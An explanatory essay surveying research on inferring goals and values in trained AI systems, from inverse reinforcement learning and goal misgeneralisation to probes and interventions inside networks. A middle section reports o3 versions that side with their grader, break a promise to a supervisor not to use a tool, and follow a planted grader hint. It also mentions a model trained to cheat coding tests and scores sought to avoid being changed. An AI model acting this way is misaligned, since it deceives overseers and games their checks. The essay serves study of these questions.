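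Bellot and colleagues describe two models of the disease that fit the training data equally well. In one, treatment A would work for 1 in 5 new patients and treatment B for 4 in 5, while in the other, A would work for 4 in 5 and B for 2 in 5. An observer who has seen only the system's past behaviour can't tell which model it has learned, and so can't predict which treatment it will choose. Bellot and colleagues also prove under what conditions an observer can rule out some of a system's choices in a new situation. Loosely, this is easier if the new conditions were already common in training.

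The Pong result therefore has two possible explanations. The network may never have had the goal of returning the ball, or it may have had that goal and relied on the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. Similarly, a sailor who steers by a lighthouse may run aground when the lamp fails, despite wanting to reach the harbour.

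## Whether behaviour can show which goals or values a system has

The Pong result has two explanations because more than one combination of goals and beliefs fits the same moves. Anyone who infers goals from behaviour faces this difficulty. Engineers call the automated version of this inference *inverse reinforcement learning* because it reverses the usual problem, starting with a policy and looking for a reward function under which that policy is best.

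### One policy, many goals

Ng and Russell pointed out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) that the problem of inferring a system's rewards from its behaviour always has a useless answer. If every reward is zero, every policy earns the same total, so every policy is optimal. An observer can therefore explain anything a system does by saying that it is indifferent to everything.

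The measure devised by MacDermott and colleagues disposes of this answer, because indifference predicts a system's moves no better than chance. It doesn't dispose of the next one. Ng, Harada and Russell had shown in 1999 that engineers can change a reward function in a certain way, called *potential-based shaping*, without changing which policy is best. They give each state $s$ any number they like, its potential $\Phi(s)$, and then replace the reward $R$ for moving from $s$ to $s'$ with

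$$R' = R + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the two-cell corridor, suppose s2 has a potential of 20, and s1 and the outside have a potential of 0. With a discount of 0.9, the rewards become:

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right from s1, into s2 | 0 | 18 |
| Left from s1, into the wall | 0 | 0 |
| Right from s2, out of the corridor | 10 | −10 |
| Left from s2, back to s1 | 0 | −20 |

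Going straight out is still the best policy, even though the shaped rewards, read as a list of likes and dislikes, would mean that the system loves the second cell and hates leaving the corridor. The return from going straight out is 18 + 0.9 × (−10) = 9, the same as before. Shuttling between the cells to collect the 18 repeatedly gains nothing, because each return to s1 gives a reward of −20 one step later, and 0.9 × (−20) = −18 cancels the 18.

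Rearranging the corridor would not help an observer tell these two reward functions apart, since the result holds however the moves connect the cells. The two functions may not express different goals at all. From any given starting point, every policy's two totals differ by the same amount, so both functions rank all policies in the same order, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do with temperatures. But the observer can't recover how much each step matters, and so can't tell which states a system seeks for their own sake and which it treats as means.

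Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) raised a problem that is harder to solve in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. Ng and Russell had assumed that the observed system chooses well. People often don't, so an observer has to work out both what they want and how good they are at getting it, but behaviour alone shows only the combination of the two.

Suppose a system can do A or B and always does A. At least three explanations fit:

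| Supposed goal | Supposed way of choosing |
| --- | --- |
| A is worth 1 and B is worth 0 | Takes the option worth most |
| A is worth −1 and B is worth 0 | Takes the option worth least |
| Both are worth 0 | Takes A regardless |

In the second row, the system perfectly avoids what it wants. It acts just like a system that perfectly pursues the opposite, and would do so in every new situation, because the outcome one system values most is the outcome the other values least.

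Choosing the simplest explanation of a system's behaviour doesn't reliably identify its goal. A system that chooses the actions that most advance a goal behaves just like one that chooses the actions that least advance the opposite goal. The first explanation can be turned into the second by putting a minus sign in front of the goal and replacing "most" with "least". In a computer program, that might add a few characters, however complex the goal is. Armstrong and Mindermann proved more generally that some absurd explanations are always almost as short as the shortest one. They also argued that the true account of a human being is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to describe real desires and real biases separately, so a preference for short explanations would count against the truth.

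In the two-action case, the perfect avoider seems to be only a pursuer with odd labels. Wanting something is partly a matter of being disposed to bring it about, so a number that a system always minimises doesn't measure what it wants. This point is less help with a smoker who buys cigarettes on eight days out of ten and says that they want to give up. They may want cigarettes and usually get them, or want to stop and usually fail. The purchases fit both descriptions, and counting the person's words as further behaviour only raises the question of how far to trust those words. An observer has to assume something about the person's competence or sincerity. The same is true of a trained system that does a task badly.

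### The coin at the end of the level

Behaviour can distinguish many rival goals, because they would lead to different actions in some situations. The behaviour of all four maze runners fits "reach the exit", "end the run" and "get to that corner" equally well, but if someone moved the exit, these goals would no longer all lead to the same actions.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran the best-known experiments of this kind in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). One used CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin always lay at the far right of the level, and collecting it gave the only reward. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the trained network often ran past it or jumped over it and carried on to the far end, still dodging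 obstacles and enemies.

They distinguished this from ordinary incompetence. They counted a failure of ability if the character died or got stuck, and a failure of the goal to carry over, which they called *goal misgeneralisation*, if it reached the end of the level without the coin. They also trained more networks with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Goal misgeneralisation became rarer as the share of those levels rose.

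Their mazes gave similar results. A network trained with cheese always in the top-right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Another, trained to reach a yellow line, tended to choose a yellow gem over a red line. In a third game, reward came from opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the network kept collecting keys it didn't need.

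These experiments are good evidence against one description of each network, but weaker evidence for any replacement. For example, "It is trying to get the coin" fails once the coin moves. The CoinRun network might instead be aiming at the wall at the end of the level or at being as far right as possible, or it might only have a habit of moving right and good reactions to obstacles. The hand-written table in the maze would also lead to the exit's old location after someone moved the exit, and nobody would conclude that the table had wanted to reach that corner.

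The choice between gem and line is less informative than it looks. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports training more than 1,000 networks on a simplified version of the task. It traces the apparent preference for yellow to networks having learned to detect the goal through one arbitrary colour channel of the image. Repeating the training with a different random seed, which changes only the chance events during training, could change which object a network went for. Networks that had the same reward and levels, and behaved the same way during training, still ended up with different dispositions.

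### Predicting preferences from training

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to use a network's training history to predict which of many possible wrong goals it would learn. They trained networks in small mazes to reach an object with a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. The reward was 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other move. Some networks had a second stage of training with a different object. They then put each network in mazes with two objects, 100 times for each of 276 possible pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

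Training had not required these choices to be consistent, because the network had never had to choose between two rewarded objects. Brown and Young tested for consistency by giving each object a score for each network, using the Elo method that ranks chess players. They left some pairs out when calculating the scores, and for 89.73% of those pairs the scores correctly predicted which object the network would reach more often. So the networks had a nearly consistent ranking, even over objects that were new to them.

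The rankings reflected both stages of training. A network that had learned to reach red things and then trained on a goal that wasn't red still tended to go for red things. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature gained influence, and the new feature in the second goal gained less than it otherwise would have. Shape usually had more influence than colour, the reverse of what the yellow gem result had suggested.

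One proposed explanation of these effects comes from a method called *latent policy gradients*. It simulates ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, rather than the network's 4.8 million adjustable numbers. Each of the ten represents how strongly the network tends to go to objects with that feature. An object's value is the sum of the numbers for its features, and the chance of going to it rises with its value. The method trains the ten numbers on the same sequence of goals as the network, adjusting them in whichever direction would have earned more reward.

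In a simplified version, each stage of training raises the value of the current goal to a fixed level, say 4, and shares the increase equally between the goal's features. A network that trains on a red cross and then on a black cross would go through these steps:

| | Red | Black | Cross |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| After the black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |

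When the second stage begins, a black cross is worth 2 because of its shape. It needs only 2 more, and half of that goes to black, so black ends up worth 1. Red stays at 2 because nothing in the second stage affects it. If this network is later given a choice between a red ring and a black diamond, with both new shapes worth 0, it should reach the red one about 2.7 times as often as the black one ($e^{2}$ against $e^{1}$). If the two stages were reversed, it would reach the black one more often by the same ratio, even though it would have trained on the same goals.

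The full method also allows some features to be learned faster than others, and lets training on one feature affect another. If crosses were learned three times as fast as red, the first stage would give 3 to the cross and 1 to red. Brown and Young fitted 57 such settings, shared by all 298 networks in the study. The method predicted the networks' choices better than every alternative they tried, including one based only on the last stage of training. It also predicted the choices of two-stage networks when fitted only to single-stage ones. But an alternative that left out the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order explains only a little of the variation.

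The study used one kind of network, one training algorithm, one kind of maze, and a single random seed for each network. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's findings suggest that some of the preferences might have differed on a second run, but the broad patterns are unlikely to be accidents, given the number of similar training sequences.

Brown and Young speak of what the networks value. A consistent ranking is weak evidence of valuing in the ordinary sense, since a steel ball rolling among magnets would show one too. It would mostly end up at the stronger of any two magnets, and scores for the magnets would predict where it goes. The experiments do establish that a disposition formed by reward can outlast the reward, combine with later ones and show up in places where nobody trained it. This is at least how one would expect values to behave if reward could produce them, and it fits Turner's view that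 reward shapes a system without becoming its aim.

### Setting the grader against the user

Turner's argument about reward did not settle the case of language models. A model that does what its users want will act the same way as one that does what it predicts will score well, as long as the grader rewards what users want.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to separate the two by changing what a model believes. In the paper, a model seeks reward to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards affect what it does. The grader is the process that scores the model's outputs in training, tests or use.

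The researchers trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks, written as though some false claim were true. Telling the model in its instructions what the grader likes would not work well, because a capable model may take this for a test and act accordingly. The simplest experiments used a claim about programming style. Python programmers can build a list with an ordinary loop or with a more compact expression called a comprehension, and neither is more correct.

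Suppose one copy of a model reads that the grader rewards comprehensions, and then writes more of them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. The researchers met this problem in early trials. A model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law, and started using them.

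They therefore gave each copy two beliefs that conflict. One copy learned that the grader rewards comprehensions while users prefer loops, and the other learned the reverse. If $G$ stands for the grader, $D$ for the other party and $f$ for the use of comprehensions, the measure is

$$\text{gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

A model that used comprehensions 70% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second would have a gap of 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its users as closely as this one followed the grader would have a gap of −40.

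Højmark and colleagues applied this to several versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one long reinforcement learning run that aimed only to improve ability and included no safety training. They compared the grader with users, with OpenAI's leadership and with an invented European regulation, which served as a control. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When neither party in the conflict was the grader, the gap between the two changed comparatively little. This makes it unlikely that later versions had simply become more responsive to whatever they read in the documents.

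A further experiment was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. The longer paper on the same work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
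| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The late version's reasoning often included the choice explicitly. In a separate test, a late version was asked for a random odd number, alongside a stray block of data that mentioned a grader rewarding even numbers. It reasoned that it should return an even number and answered 4.

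To check the measure, the researchers trained three copies of an open model, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, each copy's choices favoured the party it had learned to please. They also tested a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. Its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

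The trend may be specific to o3's training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried the method on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The result is evidence against the idea that any reinforcement learning on such tasks will make a model side with its grader, though one failed replication on a different model doesn't refute the o3 result.

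The evidence for o3 is stronger than the evidence from the mazes. Højmark and colleagues changed one of the model's beliefs, as well as observing it in a new setting, and its behaviour changed accordingly. This rules out the explanation that o3 just repeats whatever moves once earned reward. The result matters on the process view as well as the behaviour view, because it shows something about what produces the model's choice.

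This evidence still doesn't show what the model ultimately wants. An employee whose work changes whenever the boss's opinions change may want a promotion, fear dismissal or think the boss knows best. Similarly, a model might seek a high score for its own sake or to avoid being changed, and Højmark and colleagues say that their definition doesn't distinguish between the two. A more mundane possibility is that training on thousands of graded tasks has taught the model to treat the grader's standard as the definition of the task. The model would then be trying to do the task properly but misunderstanding what the task is. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several similar aims are about as plausible as seeking reward. For example, a system that wanted its own habits to survive training would also have reason to seek high scores.

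The claim that a model seeks reward also covers only a stated range of inputs, in this case mostly coding tasks, and talk of "values" tends to hide this limit. A model could follow graders when it writes code and ignore them in conversation.

### Why variety might not help

Varied training can make a system more likely to pursue the intended goal, but it can't rule out that the system is pursuing high reward instead. Moving the coin in some of the training levels separated it from the far wall, and the CoinRun networks became better at going for coins. Developers can't separate high reward from the behaviour they reward, because that behaviour gets high reward by definition. A system that seeks reward and correctly works out what the grader wants will therefore do well in every environment they add.

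*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research and three other organisations, presents a mathematical framework for studying why some traits become more common during training. It predicts that more varied training with the same total compute will favour strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

Training can spread a habit in much the way natural selection spreads a trait. Suppose a model produces 100 responses, and 20 of them begin by considering what the grader will check. Of those 20, 15 succeed, while 40 of the other 80 succeed. If training made each kind of response as common as its share of the successes, the habit would rise from 20% of responses to 27% (15 of 55), although nobody had rewarded the habit itself. Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*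 (2026) tracks traits of this kind with the Price equation, which biologists devised to describe selection. In a constructed example where a trait was correlated with good answers but did not affect the score, the equation matched the trait's rise very closely. A trait that no response displayed could not spread, even if it would have been useful.

Training in more varied environments can favour general strategies, because a trick that works in only one environment has to be learned there. If 1,000 practice runs are split evenly among 10 environments, a model gets 100 chances to learn each local trick, but with 1,000 environments it gets only one. A general strategy can improve on every run, if what the model learns in one environment carries over to the next. *Physics of RL*, an essay with a simple mathematical model of this competition, similarly concludes that even a habit that is very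 rare at the start can win if there are enough environments.

That conclusion depends on reward-seeking giving some advantage to begin with and carrying over to new environments at least as well as local skills do. The essay presents it as a hypothesis that still needs testing on real models. Readers fairly objected that thinking about the grader may be useless without the local skill, in which case a model might as well improve the skill. They also pointed out that other things work across environments without being reward-seeking, such as arithmetic, reading instructions carefully and wanting to be helpful. Van der Weij and colleagues predict which strategies will spread, and a strategy that spreads because it is general could be a good one.

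### Asking a language model what it prefers

Researchers can study language models more directly by asking them what they prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two outcomes they preferred. They put each question in both orders, so that a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent. They then fitted a score to each outcome, much as Brown and Young later did with coloured shapes, and checked how well the scores predicted the answers.

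The answers of more capable models fitted such scores better and contained fewer cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The researchers calculated from GPT-4o's answers that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They concluded that value systems emerge in language models as the models improve.

Other researchers doubt that such answers reveal anything so stable. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave models a popular political questionnaire that requires a choice from fixed answers. The models answered substantially differently when they could reply freely, and rewording the questions also changed the results. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that small changes in question format could shift the cultural values a model seemed to have. When they revisited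 the comparisons between lives and allowed the model to answer that it had no preference, much of the apparent ranking by nationality disappeared.

The evidence is mixed. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024), Moore, Deshpande and Yang asked models 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics and found their answers fairly consistent across rewordings, translations and changes of format. The answers were less consistent on controversial subjects such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones. People also change their answers when someone rewords a question, and we don't conclude that they have no values. An effect of wording matters much only if it is large compared with the differences the scores are meant to measure, as it seems to have been with the lives.

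Even perfectly stable answers might not come from a language model's own preferences. The model learns from text by people who have preferences, and could answer consistently because it has learned what a certain sort of person would say. Mazeika and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that larger models also tended to choose the higher-scoring outcome in more open questions, but those answers still only describe choices. The late version of o3 promised not to use the tool, but whether it then used the tool depended on what it believed about the grader, which questions about honesty alone would not have revealed.

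An essay in the Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter suggests that "values" may be a misleading metaphor for language models because their behaviour varies so much with context. It proposes measuring what models do in realistic situations instead, such as whether a model asked to plan a company dinner considers animals without being reminded. This is a sensible way to predict what models will do, but the variation is weaker evidence against values, since a general concern can show itself differently at a dinner and in a debate. However, if a model shows concern for animals only when someone mentions them, it has at most a habit of saying the right thing when the topic comes up.

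## What has been found inside trained systems

Researchers learned something about what drives o3's choices by changing its beliefs, without looking inside it. They can also record the numbers a network computes between input and output, and change them while it runs. Such experiments matter most to defenders of the process view, who otherwise have to guess from a system's training how it chooses its moves.

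### Reading activations and changing them

The numbers a network computes for an input are its *activations*. After training, the network's weights stay fixed, but its activations change with each input. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from the activations. A linear probe scores each possible answer by multiplying each activation by a learned number and adding the results, then picks the highest-scoring answer.

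Suppose a probe reads two activations, 0.5 and 2, from a maze-running network. It scores "about to go up" as twice the first activation and "about to go right" as the second. The scores are 1 and 2, so it predicts "right". If such predictions are usually correct, the activations carry information about the next move.

But the two activations might be a by-product that has no effect on the network's move. The probe might also be computing the best move itself, since a powerful classifier could find it from a copy of the maze alone. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and compare them with probes given only the raw input.

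An *intervention* tests whether the network uses the information. In the example, an experimenter could add 2 to the first activation and let the rest of the computation run. This raises the score for "up" from 1 to 5. If the network now goes up, the activation affects its choice of move. Almost any large disturbance can change what a network does, so a good experiment also includes random changes of the same size.

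### Planning in a Sokoban player

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used both methods on a network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four target squares in a small walled grid. The player can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

The network uses the DRC design, which Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Each of its three layers has a memory that lasts from one step to the next, and the network runs through the layers three times before each move. Each memory is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square. The training was model-free, and the network has no built-in search procedure.

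Bush and colleagues define planning much as the process view does, without requiring a separate, explicit model of the environment. They guessed that the network would plan using two properties of each square:

- the direction from which the player will next step onto it, if the player ever does;
- the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, if the player ever does.

Both properties concern the future, so the researchers could determine the correct answers only after watching a whole game. Linear probes given only the 32 numbers for a square predicted both properties far better than probes given the board itself. Across the whole board, the probes' predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

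As the network ran, these decoded paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some examples, the network seemed to plan an obvious route for a box, find that it wouldn't work, and replace it with a longer one. Computer scientists call a search from both ends *bidirectional*, and it can save a lot of work. If every position allows three moves and the route is 10 steps long, a search from one end may have to cover 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 sequences, while two searches of five steps cover 2 × 3<sup>5</sup> = 486. The saving is smaller on a grid, where many sequences lead to the same square. Bush and colleagues based the comparison with bidirectional search on examples they inspected, so it is less certain than their measurements.

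In another test, the network had to stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra runs through its layers. The decoded plans became more accurate during the wait. A lookup table would gain nothing from the pause, because the board hasn't changed. Extra time began to help the network solve more levels at about the point in training when probes could reliably decode its plans.

For the interventions, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the network takes the short route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. The two routes were for the player in 200 levels and for a box in another 200.

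| Layer changed | Player's route: probe's patterns | Player's route: random patterns | Box's route: probe's patterns | Box's route: random patterns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns worked surprisingly often on the player's route, though some sets worked much better than others. The probe's patterns did better in every case. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan also switched to the long route, which suggests the interventions worked by changing the plan.

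For the process view, this is the best evidence so far that reward alone can produce a planner, even with model-free training. But DRC is unusually well suited to planning, since it can compute for several rounds before each move and its memory is laid out like the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network of another design and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment.

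Someone who holds the behaviour view could accept all of these results. We could predict the network's play by assuming it was trying to get the boxes onto the targets, so on Dennett's view it already had that goal, and the probes only show how it pursues the goal. The interventions also fit the intentional stance, since a player who came to believe that the short route was no use would take the long one.

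### How the network builds its plans

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a similar network and found a plan that predicted its moves about 50 steps ahead. The network also "paces" in cycles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute. The researchers showed that training encourages this pacing.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later worked out much of the mechanism from this network's weights. They report that many of its 96 channels, each of which holds one number per square, stand for movement in a particular direction. If a "box right" channel is high at some square, a box there will go right. Certain weights extend a path by spreading a high value to the next square along it. Those weights are in effect part of a model of the game, because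 they encode where a push would move a box.

When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values appear at its end, and the same weights spread those values back along the path until the dead end disappears. If a square has two possible directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

To test this account, the researchers repeatedly erased the information that the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps. The network's success rate on puzzles dropped by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while doing it to a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%. When the researchers multiplied the path-growing weights by 1.4, a network trained only on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level.

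The study also illustrates the barometer problem. When the researchers tried to change the network's next move by editing the channels for the player's own path, they succeeded 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% when they used an earlier probe's patterns. The figures for the boxes' paths were 86.3% and 82.5%. They attribute the difference to the probes' partial reliance on channels that correlate with the plan but don't help produce it.

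Taufeeque and colleagues say the network is a *mesa-optimiser*, meaning a system that has learned to pursue goals through its own internal reasoning. They compare the strength of its path channels to a learned value estimate. The reward used in training fell by 0.1 with every step, but long paths don't have weaker activations than short ones, so this estimate differs from that reward. The network usually picks short routes because they are the first to connect a box to a target. The researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two routes.

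That is good evidence that the network searches internally, and some evidence that it represents a goal, since the backward search starts from the targets. It is weaker evidence of values, because the network is comparing routes to a target, and Sokoban has no other kind of outcome for it to weigh against getting boxes onto targets.

### Redirecting a maze runner

An earlier study, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), looked for goals in a network that did have two places to go, one of those from the goal misgeneralisation experiments. In its training mazes, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right.

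The researchers tried to predict whether the network would go to the cheese in about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverged. Always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time, compared with 82.4% for a formula based on three distances, including the distance to the cheese from where the routes split. They concluded that the network pursued several goals depending on the context, as one would expect from shard theory. Turner supervised the project.

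About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 channels, out of 128, that were active at the cheese's location. Replacing their activations with those from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Raising one of the 32,768 activations at that stage often sent the network towards the corresponding part of the maze.

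This control worked less well for places far from the usual route to the top right, and editing all 11 channels was only slightly better than editing one. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either, so other parts of the network must also have been tracking it.

Mini and colleagues described what they were editing as an "internal motivational API", a set of controls for the network's motives. But they may have changed its information about where the cheese was, rather than its goal. If you tell someone that their keys are in the kitchen, they will go there, but they haven't acquired a new desire. Another edit made the network more likely to head for the top-right corner. The researchers derived it by comparing a maze with a version whose top-right point was higher up, so this edit may also have changed the network's information about the maze.

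The study gives the process view some support by identifying a representation that steers behaviour, but it provides no evidence that the network compares routes. A defender of the behaviour view could say that the distance-based formula was the real discovery, because "It goes for the cheese when the cheese is near, and otherwise for the corner" describes the behaviour better than either goal alone, and anyone could have found it without examining the network's internals.

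### Searching for goals in open-ended games

*Searching for Goals* describes an attempt to find and change a part of a network that holds its current goal. The network has 5 million weights and plays *Craftax*, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft in which players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. The game seems a good place to look for such a part because it gives players many goals to pursue.

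Linear probes accurately predicted short-term aims, such as which item the network would gather next. Probes given only the game's current state did just as well, because the sensible next step is usually obvious from that state. Adding the patterns the probes had learned to the network's activations didn't change what the network pursued.

A second method worked better. The experimenter trained copies of the network on new rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, while discouraging large changes to the weights. Copying only the weights that changed most into the original network made it do as well at the new task as the retrained copy. This took between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights. When the weights for two tasks were copied in together, the network mostly pursued both.

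*Searching for Goals* interprets these weights as "goal-conditioned reflexes" that can be partly redirected, and reports no sign of long-range reasoning that could be directed at an arbitrary goal. Even the phrase "goal weights" may overstate the finding, because the weights came from new training. The experiment shows that a small change can give the network a new aim, but not that its old aims were stored in the same place. The failed probes are weak evidence that the network had no internal goals, since they tested only a few guesses and could detect only simple encodings.

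Still, the network played a complicated game without any planning that these methods could find, so defenders of the process view can't assume that every competent player works like the Sokoban network. On the behaviour view, a network that now hunts cows in many situations has acquired the goal of hunting cows, wherever the change was made.

*ForageWorld* is a survival game built on Craftax. The player sees only a small part of a 96-by-96 world, and has to find water, sleep, avoid predators and move between patches of food that run out. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained model-free networks with memory to play it. The networks first explored in widening loops from their starting point, then went back to patches they had found. They favoured patches they had visited recently and where they had seen more food, and avoided those where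 they had met more predators.

Linear probes on a network's memory could predict its position relative to the start, with better than chance accuracy, up to 50 to 100 steps into the future. The researchers take this as a sign of implicit planning, but they didn't test whether changing the decoded positions would change the network's route. A network that keeps track of its position and has regular habits might be predictable without planning.

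The networks were also trained to report their current position. When networks were trained without this extra task, the probes did no better than chance. Reward alone therefore doesn't seem to have produced the encoding, although the extra task didn't require them to report future positions. Networks trained without the task performed worse in large worlds but not in small ones.

Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in a later article with the same title, say that implicit planning is hard to distinguish from a simple rule or a series of moment-by-moment decisions using behaviour alone. Probing alone has much the same problem. The distinction matters less on the behaviour view, because the networks' choice of patches already makes it useful to describe them as seeking food and avoiding predators.

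### Maps and sub-goals in language models

Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, in grid mazes. Besides scoring its moves, they trained probes to reconstruct the maze from its activations. On 11-by-11 grids, a probe with a hidden layer identified 75.7% of squares correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The decoded maps placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but often missed walls.

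The researchers then worked out the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the model's mistakes in the real maze were optimal moves on the decoded map, so the model may have been heading for the goal but misjudged where things were. Some mistakes would be optimal by chance on any slightly wrong map, so not all of the 57.9% supports this explanation. Overall, more of the model's moves were optimal in the real maze (about 87%) than on the decoded map (82.5%). The decoded map's figure became the higher one when the researchers allowed for several possible positions of the model and the goal on that map.

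If this method proves reliable, it will help us tell a system that wants something else from one that is bad at getting what it wants, which we can't do from behaviour alone. It will also give defenders of the process view some independent evidence about a system's beliefs. Defenders of the behaviour view can use the same evidence, though Dennett would deny that we need to find a map inside the system before attributing beliefs to it.

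GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning before it moves. After the reasoning, the accuracy of the map decoded by probes fell from 75% to 60%, while the accuracy of a probe for the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. For plans of five or more moves, probes did better before the reasoning than after it. They predicted all of the first five moves correctly in only 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representations from the wider scene towards the immediate choice.

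They also tried replacing activations with those from a maze where the model or the goal was in a different place. This changed the model's choices only when they did it in every layer at once, either at the part of the text containing the maze or just before the answer. Replacing every layer's activations for the maze is close to showing the model a different maze, so it doesn't establish that the model uses the representation the probes detect to choose its moves. The researchers say they have not yet found the causal link.

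Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, found a representation that does guide what a language model writes. They gave a coding model lists of small tasks to program in order, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. A set of 122 of the model's attention heads, which bring information from earlier text to the current position, carried information about which task came next.

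The researchers fed these heads' output into a separate run of the model and asked it what operation was being performed. Answers based on output from three tokens (words or pieces of words) before the code for a task began matched what the model went on to write more than 90% of the time. When the researchers inserted the output into a program in another programming language, the model carried out the same task in that language about 87% of the time, using different words and symbols. So the heads seem to represent the task separately from the specific code used to perform it.

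The model seems to keep rereading the instructions and comparing them with the code so far, rather than storing this information once. Each time a network of this kind passes a result from one word to the next, it uses up one of its limited number of layers. When the researchers changed what a larger set of 250 heads read from the instructions, the model switched to the substituted task about 94% of the time.

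Sen Sharma and colleagues point out that philosophers and psychologists would disagree about whether this is a goal. On some theories, an intention is a single state that lasts until the job is done, and the model has no such state. On other theories, people can retrieve their goals from memory when they need them. These theories seem more reasonable, because a cook who checks the recipe before every step is still trying to make the dish.

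A defender of the process view would hope to find a state like this, which comes before the action, helps to cause it and can lead to it by different means. But the user had set all the tasks, so the state is better evidence that the model represents its instructions than that it values anything. A defender of the behaviour view would have predicted the same code from the description "it is working through the list". Both language model studies also examined finished models, so neither can show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

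### Would a goal look the same in every network?

If goals are internal states, a detector might be able to recognise them in any network. Rajcic and Søgaard tested a simple version of this idea. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to identify each network's task from its weights. Neither a linear nor a non-linear classifier did better than chance. They conclude that networks do not directly encode goals, because too many arrangements of weights can serve the same goal.

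Weights are hard to compare because an engineer can reorder the units in a layer, moving their connections with them, without changing anything the network does. Ten interchangeable units can be put in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, and a detector would have to recognise the same solution in every one. Bush and colleagues avoided this problem by training their probes on the activations of the one network they wanted to understand.

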